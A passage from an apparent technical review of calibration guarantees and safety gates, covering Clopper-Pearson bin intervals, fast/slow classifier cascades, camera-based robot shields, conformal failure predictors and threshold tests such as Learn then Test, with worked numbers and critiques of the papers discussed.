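| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 | 161 |

HyPlan looked about two steps ahead on average, compared with nine for IS-DESPOTp, and used 29% to 40% less computing time than the other planners that search. It crashed less often than LEADER, though the difference could be due to chance, and had less than half as many near misses. It also drove the most cautiously, taking 20 seconds to reach the goal, while the learned policy took 13. It still crashed in about one in eight scenes on a benchmark made up of critical situations.

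Pfaffmann and colleagues also tested versions of HyPlan with parts removed. Without calibration, the network was overconfident and the planner stopped searching too early, which made this version the fastest and the least safe. The safest and slowest version kept calibration but never used confidence to end the search early.

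## 2020: confidence intervals with a finite-sample guarantee, and a two-stage classifier built on them

In 2020, Park and colleagues proved a bound, from held-out data alone, on how often a classifier's prediction with a given confidence is wrong. None of these planners had such a bound. Their method starts from histogram binning and puts a confidence interval around the frequency observed in each bin. They then used these intervals to build two gates, one for whether a fast image classifier may answer in place of a slow one and one for whether a robot may keep moving.

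### An interval for each bin

The designer starts with a trained classifier, which may be badly calibrated, and divides the range of confidences into K bins. The algorithm puts each calibration example into the bin that matches the classifier's confidence in its top answer, and records whether that answer was right. Suppose the classifier got s of a bin's n examples right. If the examples are independent draws, estimating the bin's accuracy is the same problem as estimating a biased coin's probability of heads from s heads in n tosses.

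Clopper and Pearson solved that problem in 1934. For a chosen error probability α, the lower end L and the upper end U of their interval satisfy

P(S ≥ s | θ = L) = α/2 and P(S ≤ s | θ = U) = α/2,

where S is the number of right answers in n attempts and θ is the chance that each one is right. This is the binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for error rates, applied at both ends. When every answer in the bin was right, U is 1, and when every answer was wrong, L is 0. An empty bin gets the interval from 0 to 1.

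The last step makes all K intervals hold together. The algorithm computes each of them with α = δ/K, so any given interval misses the true accuracy with a probability of at most δ/K. The chance that at least one of them misses is no larger than the sum of these K probabilities, which is δ. This argument, the union bound, works even if the bins are not independent. (The printed proof joins the K misses with "and" where it needs "or", but the slip does not affect the result.)

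The interval taught in most statistics courses, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, is unsuitable here. After 100 right answers out of 100 its width is zero, so it would certify an accuracy of exactly 100%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports how often the 95% version of this interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 examples but only 79.2% with 592. The coverage drops because an interval based on a single observed event just reaches 0.5% with 591 examples and falls just short with 592. A gate for a safety-critical system works with error rates in this range.

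The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least as often as stated, and in many cases more often. Brown and colleagues therefore call it "wastefully conservative" and prefer other intervals unless the user insists on strict coverage. Park and colleagues required strict coverage because their theorem depends on it.

### The theorem, with numbers

Let c(x) be the true accuracy of the bin that x falls into, meaning the share of right answers among all future cases with a confidence in that bin. Let C(x) be the interval for the bin. The theorem states that

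P(c(x) ∈ C(x) for every x) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. "For every x" sounds stronger than it is. All inputs in a bin share one interval, so the theorem makes K statements, however many inputs there are. Its assumptions are the same as those of Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem.

With K = 20 and δ = 0.01, each interval may miss with probability 0.0005, split equally between its two ends. For a bin of n examples without errors, the lower end L therefore solves Lⁿ = 0.00025. The table gives L for this case and a few others.

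| Examples in the bin | Errors | Observed accuracy | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 0.920 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% | 0.974 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% | 0.960 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 98% | 0.975 |

Suppose a gate acts only on bins with a guaranteed accuracy of at least 97%. It then refuses every case in the bin with 20 errors in 1,000, although that bin's true accuracy is probably about 98%. Ten times as much data would remove these needless refusals. Certifying a stricter level of 99% for one of the 20 bins takes 826 examples without an error, and certifying 99.9% takes 8,290.

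The union bound lowers the interval's lower end only slightly. A single bin with 100 error-free examples would have a lower end of 0.948 instead of 0.920. Finer bins reduce the lower end mainly because each holds fewer examples. If a designer spreads 20,000 examples evenly over 20 bins, an error-free bin has a lower end of 0.992. Over 200 bins, the lower end drops to 0.899.

Because the union bound makes all 20 intervals hold together, the designer can look at all of them before deciding which bins to act on. But the guarantee fails if the designer keeps adding calibration examples until a bin passes, because each new check gives the bin another chance to pass by luck. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved slightly wider intervals that hold for every size of calibration set at once, so the designer can stop collecting examples at any point.

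The theorem also assumes that the bin edges are fixed in advance. In practice, designers often place them so that every bin receives the same number of calibration examples, which means the same data determine both the edges and the counts. A cautious solution is to split the data, using one part for the edges and the other for the counts. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, showed that this wastes data. On a credit-default dataset with 1,000 calibration examples, about 63% of predictions were within 5 percentage points of the true frequency with splitting, and about 79% without it. They also proved guarantees for the version without splitting. These hold because, when the edges are themselves scores from the calibration set, the examples strictly between two edges still behave like independent draws from that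 range.

### A bin's average is not an input's probability

The accuracy in the theorem is an average over all the moments in a bin. At the robot's glass doors, the network puts the danger at 0.5% when the truth is 5%. If such moments make up 2% of a bin and 0.5% is correct for the rest, the average danger is 0.59%. Suppose 10,000 calibration moments fall into this bin and 59 of them are dangerous. With 20 bins and δ = 0.01, the interval runs from about 0.4% to 0.9%. It contains the true average but lies below 1%, so a gate with a 1% limit lets the robot drive on towards the door, where the danger is 5%.

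More data would not help, because it would only narrow the interval around 0.59%. An alternative is an interval around the probability of danger for each individual image. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that no useful method of this kind exists without further assumptions. No image ever occurs twice, so a dataset has only one label per image. Such a dataset looks the same whether every image has a 1% chance of danger or 1% of the images are certainly dangerous and the rest certainly safe. A method that is valid in all possible worlds must therefore give intervals wide enough to cover both cases.

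Barber also showed that if the danger is 1% for every image and the method is guaranteed to be right 99% of the time, its intervals must have an average width of at least 0.5, no matter how large the dataset is. Intervals that wide are useless for a gate with a 1% limit. The result applies whenever the inputs have a continuous distribution, meaning that no exact input has a positive probability. An assumption about how smoothly the danger changes from one image to the next would make narrower intervals possible, but nobody can check it from the data alone.

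Gupta and colleagues extended the argument from images to continuous scores, which also almost never repeat. They proved that no method that maps different scores to different scores, as temperature scaling does, can guarantee, for every distribution, that calibration error shrinks to zero as the data grow. Binning can, because it gives many inputs the same value. Park and colleagues' guarantee is therefore coarse partly because any such guarantee requires inputs to share values, although a designer can still choose bins that separate doors from corridors if there is some way to tell them apart.

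The same paper by Gupta and colleagues contains simultaneous intervals for all bins, derived from a different inequality. In the notation used here, the distance between the observed and the true frequency in a bin is at most

√(2V·ln(3K/δ)/n) + 3·ln(3K/δ)/n,

where V is the variance of the labels in the bin. For an error-free bin V is zero and only the second term remains. With K = 20 and δ = 0.01, this gives a lower end of 0.739 for 100 examples and 0.974 for 1,000, against 0.920 and 0.992 with Clopper-Pearson. The formula is convenient in proofs because it shows how the width depends on n and K. For a gate that needs to certify a high accuracy from limited data, the exact binomial calculation is clearly the better tool.

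### Why a gate needs the guarantee in every bin

Kumar and colleagues had bounded only the average calibration error. They proved that the square of this error is at most twice the square of the error for the best correction function in a chosen family, plus a term that shrinks with more data. If no function in the family fits well, the guarantee is weak.

Gupta and Ramdas give a small example in which the average calibration error is lower than the error in the bin that matters to a gate. A predictor outputs 0.2 in 90% of cases and 0.8 in the other 10%, while the true frequencies are 0.3 and 0.6. The average error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11, and in 90% of cases the output is within 0.1 of the true frequency. But a gate that requires an output of at least 0.75 acts only when the predictor outputs 0.8, and it is wrong 40% of the time instead of the expected 20%. A guarantee for every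 bin covers such outputs however rare they are, though a rare bin has few calibration examples and therefore a wide interval.

Another kind of guarantee applies to a set of answers instead of a single answer. In *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020), the set for an input contains every label whose predicted probability exceeds a cut-off. Calibration data determine the cut-off, so that the sets contain the true label at a rate the user chooses, again with high probability over the calibration set. Park and colleagues object that a set does not give the confidence of the most likely answer. A gate could allow action only when the set has a single member, but the guarantee covers all sets together, so single-member sets could be wrong more often than the guaranteed error rate if larger sets are wrong less often.

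### The test on ImageNet

Park and colleagues tested the intervals on ResNet101, a 101-layer image classifier. They used 20,000 images from the ImageNet validation set for calibration and 10,000 for testing, with 20 bins and δ = 0.01. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.79% for the network's raw confidences, 1.66% after temperature scaling and 0.99% after histogram binning. They report an ECE range of 0 to 3.76% for their own method.

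To get the lower end of that range, they chose the value in each bin's interval closest to the bin's accuracy on the test images, then averaged the remaining gaps. This gave zero because every interval contained its bin's test accuracy. For the upper end, they chose the value farthest from the test accuracy. The range is not a confidence interval for the ECE, and the 3.76% mostly reflects how wide the intervals are. It does not mean the method was badly calibrated. The intervals were wider with only 2,000 calibration images.

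The experiment shows that the intervals can be fairly narrow on a realistic problem. The theorem guarantees that at most 1% of calibration sets lead to a miss in any bin. Checking this would take hundreds of calibration sets, and the experiment used only one, so it is a weak test of the theorem. No such check is needed as long as the theorem's assumptions hold, as they do for a random split of a single dataset.

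The guarantee may well fail in use, and Park and colleagues exclude adversarial images and changes in the mix of inputs. For a changed mix, they suggest reweighting the calibration examples to match it. Gupta and colleagues proved a bound for this approach. It holds if the designer knows exactly how much more or less common each input has become, and if each label is as likely for a given input as it was before. The bound's width grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. If some images become twice as common and others half as common, the ratio is 4 and the bound is 16 times as wide. Because the width shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, offsetting this would take 256 times as much data.

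### A fast classifier that defers to a slow one

Large image classifiers use the same amount of computation on easy pictures as on hard ones. The slides for a conference talk by Park, Li and colleagues (2021), *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifier*, compare AlexNet, which is fast but misclassifies 43.45% of ImageNet pictures, with ResNet152, which is slow but misclassifies only 21.69%. A cascade is meant to combine AlexNet's speed with ResNet152's accuracy by using the fast model's prediction if its confidence is at least γ and the slow model's otherwise. Falling back to the slow model takes more time and, unlike a robot's brakes, the slow model can also be wrong.

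In the experiment, the two models were parts of the same network. Park and colleagues added an extra output branch to ResNet101, a quarter of the way through. They trained only the branch and left the layers it shares with the slow network unchanged. If the branch is confident, the network returns the branch's answer. If not, the computation continues from the same point, so the early layers don't have to run again.

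The user sets a tolerated added error ξ, and the aim is

P(cascade wrong) − P(slow model wrong) ≤ ξ.

The cascade gives the slow model's answer for every image that does not exit, so it can add errors only on images that exit and on which the two models disagree. Among these, the cascade loses accuracy when the fast model is wrong and the slow one right, gains accuracy when the reverse is true, and does neither when both are wrong. The fast model's error rate on all images that exit is a poor measure of the added errors, because it also counts many images that the slow model gets wrong too.

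Let r be the share of all images that exit with a disagreement. Among those images, let w₁ be the share that the fast model gets wrong and w₂ the share that the slow model gets wrong. Then

added error = r·(w₁ − w₂).

Images that both models get wrong count in w₁ and in w₂, so they cancel. The algorithm puts a Clopper-Pearson interval around each of the three quantities, with an error probability of δ/3 each. If a plus marks the upper end of an interval and a minus the lower end, the added error is at most

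r⁺·w₁⁺ − r⁻·w₂⁻.

Suppose 600 of 20,000 calibration images exit with a disagreement. The fast model is wrong on 420 of them and the slow model on 260, including 80 on which both are wrong. The cascade therefore makes 160 more errors than the slow model, which is 0.8% of all images. With δ = 0.01, r lies between 2.66% and 3.38%, w₁ is at most 75.3% and w₂ is at least 37.5%. The added error is then at most about 1.5%, which is within a 2% tolerance. Much of the gap between 0.8% and 1.5% exists because the bound combines the worst case for w₁ with the best case for w₂, although both come from the same 600 images.

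The paper's displayed formula for the intervals has a misprint that matters to anyone implementing the method. It uses the probability that each model is correct, where the bound needs the probability that it is wrong. In the example, the printed formula would give a limit of about −0.1%, as if the cascade were sure to beat the slow model. The theorem is unaffected because the proof in the appendix uses error rates. The reported results also fit the corrected formula. With the printed one, the threshold search would have favoured exits on which the fast model is wrong, and would probably have let nearly every image exit.

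The algorithm searches for the lowest γ that keeps the bound within ξ. A lower threshold lets more images exit early, so with two models the lowest permitted γ gives the fastest cascade. With M models, the algorithm sets the thresholds one at a time, starting with the fastest model, and divides δ among 3(M − 1) intervals. Letting early exits use up the tolerance first makes sense because they save the most time, but Park and colleagues prove that this is optimal only for two models. The theorem states that the added error is at most ξ with probability at least 1 − δ, but its proof does not account for testing many thresholds on the same calibration images. Later cascades handle this problem with statistical tests.

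### What the guarantee cost in speed

Park and colleagues ran the cascade with 20,000 calibration images and a tolerance of ξ = 0.02. The paper gives δ as 0.001, but the slides give 0.01. The slow network was wrong on 22.32% of the test images, so the limit on the cascade's error was 24.32%. Park and colleagues compared the cascade with three alternatives. Two used a fixed threshold of about 76%, which is 100% minus that limit, one on the raw confidence and the other on the temperature-scaled confidence. The third ran the same search but used the observed frequencies instead of the ends of the intervals.

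| Method | Error | Operations per image (billions) | GPU time (μs) | CPU time (μs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow network alone | 22.32% | 7.83 | 2.95 | 214.31 |
| Fixed threshold, raw confidence | 22.34% | 6.60 | 1.78 | 104.24 |
| Fixed threshold, temperature scaling | 22.22% | 6.83 | 1.81 | 109.57 |
| Search with observed frequencies | 24.54% | 4.62 | 1.19 | 70.72 |
| Search with intervals | 23.26% | 5.33 | 1.34 | 85.58 |

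With intervals, the cascade needed 32% fewer operations than the slow network and about 55% less time on a graphics processor. It added 0.94 percentage points of error out of the 2 that the user allowed. The rest of the tolerance went unused because the search has to allow for an unlucky calibration set. The gate therefore refused some images needlessly, sending them to the slow network when the cascade could have let them exit and stayed within the limit.

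The search with observed frequencies saved 41% of the operations but exceeded the limit by 0.22 percentage points. That is 22 errors on 10,000 test images, which could be chance. Still, we should expect a search like this to exceed the limit for roughly half of all calibration sets, because it uses up the whole tolerance according to its own estimate and leaves no margin.

The two fixed thresholds erred in the other direction and used very little of the error tolerance. Temperature scaling even produced a slightly lower error than the slow network. A branch that is at least 76% confident is usually right, and when it is wrong, the slow network is often wrong too. The threshold does not account for these shared errors, so it sends many images to the slow network for no benefit. According to the paper, these baselines do not improve the running time, but its own measurements show that they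 cut operations by 16% and 13%, and GPU time by about 40%. The interval method is still better, but by less than that remark suggests.

The cascade with intervals stayed within the error limit in every setting Park and colleagues tried. More calibration images made it faster, because the intervals shrank and the search could lower the threshold. Reducing δ from 10% to 0.01% made it slower and moved the error further below the limit.

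The limit applies to the average over all images and doesn't restrict which images the added errors fall on. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if they are equally common, 2% of the images amounts to 20 whole classes. A cascade could misclassify every image in 20 classes that the slow network classified perfectly and still satisfy the theorem.

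## 2020 to 2025: deciding from a camera image whether a robot may continue

Park and colleagues' second gate determines whether a robot with a camera may keep moving. If it may not, the robot brakes, which helps only while there is still room to stop. The robot must therefore predict whether it could still stop after its next move, as well as whether that move would end in a collision.

### The shield and recoverable states

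*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) had solved this problem for robots that know where every obstacle is. It combines two policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. The task policy, typically a neural network, pursues the goal but may be unsafe. The backup policy brings the robot to rest, for example by braking hard. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the robot safely to rest from there within a set number of steps. A rule called the shield runs the task policy while the robot's state remains recoverable and the backup policy otherwise.

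Before each move, the robot's computer simulates the action that the task policy proposes, then the backup policy from the resulting state. If the simulated robot comes safely to rest, the real robot carries out the proposed action; otherwise it carries out the backup policy's action. Suppose the robot is moving toward a wall at 2 m/s, needs 1 m to brake, and covers 0.2 m in one step. It may take another step only if the wall is at least 1.2 m away. At 1.1 m, another step would leave it 0.9 m from the wall, too close to brake without a collision.

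The safety proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, in a recoverable state. From any recoverable state, it either takes an action that the simulation has shown to lead to another recoverable state, or follows the backup policy along a path to rest already known to be safe. It therefore never leaves the recoverable states, however bad the task policy is. It returns to the task policy as soon as the check passes again, so it doesn't have to stop completely.

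The simulation needs an exact model of the robot's movement and the positions of the obstacles. A robot with only a camera image doesn't have those positions, so it can't run the simulation. Park and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate, from the image, the probability that the state is unrecoverable. Under their slightly different definition, a state is recoverable if the robot can take the task policy's next action and then still stop safely. If the estimate reaches a threshold γ, the robot brakes and stays where it is, for example to ask a person for help.

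### Choosing the threshold from failed runs

The user sets a tolerated accident rate ξ per run and a failure probability δ. A limit on the network's error rate per image would not be enough, because a run contains many images and the errors on successive ones are related. The algorithm therefore uses a single image from each failed run:

1. Run the task policy without a shield from many random starting points in a simulator, and count a run as failed if it reaches an unrecoverable state.
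2. Keep the image from the first unrecoverable state of each failed run.
3. Compute an upper limit r⁺ on the policy's failure rate, using a Clopper-Pearson interval with error probability δ/2.
4. For a candidate γ, count the kept images on which the network's output is below γ, and compute an upper limit m⁺ on this miss rate in the same way.
5. Choose the highest γ for which r⁺ · m⁺ ≤ ξ.

A higher γ means fewer stops, so the highest permitted value gives the robot the best chance of reaching its goal. With that value, the theorem bounds the shielded robot's accident rate by ξ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration runs.

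Runs without a shield are enough because a shielded and an unshielded robot that start at the same point take the same path until the shielded one brakes. The shielded robot stops safely if it brakes in or before the first unrecoverable state. Braking in that state is still safe because the previous state was recoverable, which means that the robot could take one more step and then stop. An accident therefore requires that the unshielded robot reaches an unrecoverable state from this starting point and that the network misses the danger in the first image of such a state. The probability of both is the failure rate times the miss rate, and the algorithm has bounded each of them. Neither set of runs depends on γ, so the designer can try every threshold on the same data.

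The printed proof differs slightly and contains a step that is not quite right. It assumes that images from first unrecoverable states have the same distribution with and without the shield, although false alarms stop some shielded runs before they reach those states. Matching runs by starting point avoids this assumption and gives the same bound. The proof also does not mention the search over many thresholds. Such a search left a gap in the cascade's guarantee, but it does no harm here because raising γ can only add misses.

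The paper is less clear about which image to use for calibration, and this matters more in practice. The main text takes the image from the first "unsafe" state, but the proof requires one from the first unrecoverable state. A network calibrated on images of the collision itself might recognise nearly all of them and still raise the alarm too late for the robot to brake.

### The test in AI Habitat

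Park and colleagues tested the shield in AI Habitat, a simulator of furnished rooms, using a navigation policy that comes with it. They trained the network on 500 runs of up to 100 steps and calibrated the threshold on another 20,000, with ξ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The policy alone was safe in about 30% of runs. At a failure rate of 70%, the network can miss at most 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%, of first failures, before any allowance for sampling error.

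That allowance is small here. If each of the roughly 14,000 failed runs contributes an image, the network must catch about 86.7% of the failures. With 200 runs and 140 failures, it would have to catch 133, or 95%. The required catch rate also depends heavily on how often the policy fails. If it failed in only 12% of runs, catching a sixth of the failures would satisfy the same ξ.

The shielded robot achieved the required safety rate of 90%, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 did not. Setting γ equal to ξ worked at ξ = 0.1 but failed at ξ = 0.03, because it equates the risk at one moment with the risk of a whole run, which builds up over many moments. A version of the algorithm that used observed frequencies instead of interval ends has no guarantee, but it did about as well as the full method, as expected, since 20,000 runs make the intervals very narrow.

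The shield also lowered the rate of goals reached, which Park and colleagues attribute to the unsafe policy. The accident rates are consistent with this. About 70% of unshielded runs end in an accident, and a run that the shield never interrupts is identical to an unshielded run, so at most about 30% of runs can reach the goal safely. To bring accidents down to 10%, the shield has to stop the robot in at least 60% of runs, which would otherwise have ended in accidents. Any false alarms in the safe 30% add to these stops, and the theorem does not limit them.

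### Where the assumptions can fail

The calibration required thousands of failures, which is practical only in a simulator. Park and colleagues say they do not address the gap between simulated and real images. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, narrow that gap with a network that generates camera images for any position. For a random sample of starting points, they verify in advance that the controller stays safe for a set number of steps on every image the generator can produce. Their guarantee assumes that the generator can closely reproduce every real image, which is also hard to establish.

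The shield's theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. On a slippery floor, a robot may be able to stop from a given distance one time and not the next. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the simulation-based shield to random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also removes the need for a known model and requires only that a state be recoverable with high probability. Both methods use the robot's state as input, rather than images.

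Brakes can also fail, and if they fail in 1% of stops, the accident rate can exceed ξ by up to one percentage point. The problem is larger when the backup policy is a neural network. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to calibrate the switch to a learned backup policy that may be wrong. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the switching threshold while the system runs. Its guarantee limits how often, on average, the system takes actions that the learned safety function rates as unsafe. If that function is wrong, accidents may be more frequent than this limit.

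The rule against resuming after a stop is the most restrictive assumption. Bastani's robot can resume because the simulation runs a new check at every state. Park's threshold is valid only for runs from the calibrated distribution of starting points, and a robot that has just stopped in front of a cupboard is not at a typical starting point. Even if it were, every restart would add another ξ of risk. Ten stretches of driving with a 10% risk each carry a 65% risk overall if they are independent.

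### Calibrating with few failures

Conformal prediction needs far fewer failures if the designer accepts a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tuned warning systems for drivers and for robot grasping to a miss rate of ε with as few as 1/ε examples. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watched simulated quadcopter flights and stopped any that became unsafe. The system warns when the current state is close to a stopping point and not similarly close to a state from a safe flight. As in Park's proof, only the first error of each failed run matters, and the rate of accidents without a warning is at most the miss rate times the policy's failure rate.

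Feldman and colleagues tested a policy that uses a camera to fly through a gate. One annotator labelled 200 flights and judged 45 unsafe. They used 30 of the unsafe flights and 100 safe ones as data, and the average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit for every image compression method they tried.

They also tested changing conditions by varying how often the quadcopter started near each of two groups of pillars in a room. The miss rate stayed close to the intended 5% as long as at least a quarter of the calibration flights started near each group. When all the calibration flights started near one group, the miss rate rose sharply as flights near the other group became more common.

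A warning prevents an accident only if the robot can act on it. In another test, the unmodified policy collided in 52% of flights, so with a miss rate of 10%, 5.2% of flights should head for a collision without a warning. When a warning triggered a backup controller that steered towards earlier safe flights and then handed back control, 14% of 50 flights still ended in a collision. Over 20 repetitions, the accident rate came close to the product of the unmodified policy's collision rate and the miss rate, but no theorem guarantees this. Adding the dangerous region to the planner as an obstacle did worse, with collisions in 32% of flights. The altered planner went to places the original had not visited and hit the corners of the obstacles.

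### Bounding false alarms as well as misses

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) bounds needless alarms as well as missed failures. Its failure predictor is a neural network that takes recent camera images and predicts whether the policy will fail later in the run. A prediction is wrong if the policy fails without an earlier alarm, or if an alarm comes during a run that would have succeeded. Each run in a new environment counts as a single example, so correlation between successive images again does not invalidate the bound.

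Park's calibration starts with a finished network. Farid and colleagues used PAC-Bayes theory, which allows the same data to train the predictor and certify it. It applies to a probability distribution over networks, from which the robot draws one at random. The designer fixes an initial distribution P₀, then trains a new one, P, on N environments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most

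training error + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)),

where KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution. Extensive fitting to the data therefore costs some of the guarantee. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 2.2 percentage points even if training changes nothing. To keep the movement small, Farid and colleagues trained the initial distribution on separate environments.

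A predictor can have a low bound on total errors and still miss every failure. In a constructed example where 12.5% of runs fail, the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm. Farid and colleagues therefore proved another bound, on a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Putting all the weight on misses divides the penalty by roughly the share of runs that fail and adds a term for the uncertainty in that share. The penalty of 2.2 points grows to about 9 if a quarter of runs fail. If 1% fail, it exceeds 200 and the bound is useless. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time may need a very large number of examples.

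They tested the predictor on a drone that avoids obstacles and a robot arm that picks up mugs. The table gives the errors they found and the bound on all wrong predictions.

| Task | Failure rate of the policy (simulation) | Bound on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, obstacles placed at random | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, some obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
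| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, medium policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The bounds are close to the simulated error rates. But for the arm's best policy, a predictor that never raised an alarm would be wrong only 12.4% of the time, so a bound of 8.7% is a modest improvement. The real drone would have crashed 11 times without the predictor, and the alarm came in time in every case. Eleven successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence. The drone's depth images were computed from obstacle positions measured by motion capture, so the trials did not test a real camera.

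The drone takes about half a second to stop, and the camera takes ten images in that time. The error formula counts an alarm as correct even if it comes only one image before the crash. The bound therefore covers stopping in time only if the designer marks each failure as occurring at least ten images before the crash. Park's proof similarly requires using the first unrecoverable state rather than the collision.

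### Calibrating the obstacles instead of the alarm

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) returns to planning with explicit obstacle locations, and calibrates the estimates of those locations. An existing network on a four-legged robot draws a three-dimensional box around each object it detects. Because the boxes may be too small or misplaced, the method enlarges all of them by a fixed margin. An ordinary safe planner then keeps the robot in the remaining free space and out of states from which a collision is inevitable.

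To find the margin, Dixit and colleagues placed chairs at random in 400 simulated rooms. For each room, they computed the smallest margin at which the enlarged boxes contained every chair visible from each of 2,000 possible robot positions. They then ranked the 400 margins from smallest to largest and chose one high in the ranking. For a tolerated rate of 15%, ordinary conformal prediction would use the 341st. They wanted the guarantee to hold for 99% of calibration sets, which requires the 357th by the binomial calculation.

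The margin is set for the worst case over positions because calibration changes the robot's behaviour. Larger boxes lead the planner along different paths, from which the robot sees the chairs at angles that may be rare in data collected with the original boxes. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by ending the run at the first intervention. A margin that works from every position lets the robot keep moving and combine its views. If a spot lies outside the enlarged boxes in any one view, the robot can treat it as free from then on, so the space it considers blocked shrinks quickly.

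The calibrated margin was about 0.75 m. A comparison version that averaged over positions instead of taking the worst case gave a margin of 0.05 m. In simulation, that version misclassified part of an obstacle as free space more often than allowed at every tolerance tested. With the larger margin, the robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with the alternatives.

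Retraining the detector on some of the rooms can reduce the margin, but it leaves fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 rooms for retraining and 200 for calibration, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 and 100, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%.

In 30 real rooms with chairs the detector had not seen, the robot was safe in 27, or 90%, compared with the guaranteed rate of 85%. The averaging version misjudged the free space in every room and hit a chair in half of them. These results are encouraging, but 27 out of 30 is also compatible with a true safety rate of 76%. The real and simulated rooms were also not strictly exchangeable, because the real ones held four to eight chairs and the simulated ones held one to five.

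This calibration needs labelled rooms but no crashes, a major advantage over methods that learn from failed runs. However, it requires stationary obstacles and a robot that knows its own position and dynamics. The 15% is a share of rooms, so a robot that works in a single room for years may be in that 15% and could misjudge the same chair every day.

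## 2021 to 2026: cascades whose thresholds are chosen by statistical tests

In 2020, Park and colleagues set the thresholds for both of their gates by searching over many candidates on one calibration set. But each bound holds with probability 1 − δ only for a threshold fixed in advance, and the cascade's proof does not account for the search. From 2021 on, other researchers worked out when the guarantee still holds after such a search and how to correct the method when it doesn't. They then used the corrected methods to let language models skip some of their layers and to decide when a safety monitor that uses little compute should call one that uses more.

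### When a search over thresholds is safe

Suppose 20 thresholds all have a true added error slightly above the tolerance, and each has a 1% chance of passing because of a lucky calibration set. If these chances were independent, at least one threshold would pass for 18% of calibration sets. The real figure is lower because neighbouring thresholds let nearly the same images exit and so tend to pass on the same calibration sets, but the proof does not limit it to 1%.

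This problem does not arise for the shield, because raising its threshold can only add misses. A single boundary therefore separates the thresholds that meet the tolerance from those that exceed it. If the algorithm picks a threshold beyond the boundary, the bound there was too low, and so was the bound at the boundary, because a lower threshold never has more counted misses. The bound at the boundary is too low with probability at most δ, however many thresholds the algorithm tries.

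A cascade's added error can rise and fall as the threshold drops, because it is the number of errors the early exits cause minus the number they avoid. Suppose the images with confidence between 80% and 90% include many that only the slow model gets right, while those between 70% and 80% include many that only the fast model gets right. The added error might then be 1.5% at a threshold of 0.9, 2.5% at 0.8 and 1.8% at 0.7. Unsafe thresholds can therefore lie anywhere in the range, and each has its own chance of passing the test. The 2020 cascade stayed well within its limit in the experiments, so the gap probably matters more for the proof than for those results.

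### Testing each threshold

In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) proved a general form of the argument that protects the shield. They studied sets of possible answers, such as diagnoses for a brain scan, that grow as a threshold moves and so miss the truth less often. Their rule picks the most permissive threshold whose risk bound, along with those of all stricter thresholds, is below the tolerated risk. If the risk only rises or only falls as the threshold moves, it is enough for each bound to hold at its own threshold. Without that condition, they note, their proof would need a bound that holds at all thresholds at once.

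*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) dropped the condition by testing each threshold on a finite list against the null hypothesis that its true risk exceeds ξ. The test's p-value is small when calibration results as good as those observed would be unlikely under the null hypothesis. If the p-value is small enough, the designer rejects the null hypothesis and certifies the threshold. The procedure must keep the chance of certifying even one unsafe threshold at δ or less. The designer may then use any certified threshold, including the one that appears most efficient on the same data.

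The simplest such procedure, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing orders the thresholds before anyone looks at the calibration data, usually with the strictest first. It then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure.

Suppose a cascade is allowed to be wrong on at most 2% of images, δ is 5%, and the designer has 2,000 calibration images and three candidate thresholds. The designer counts the errors the cascade makes on those images at each threshold. The p-value for a threshold is the probability of getting that few errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly 2%.

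| Threshold | Errors in 2,000 images | p-value | Bonferroni (limit 1.67%) | Fixed sequence (limit 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 (1.0%) | 0.03% | certified | certified |
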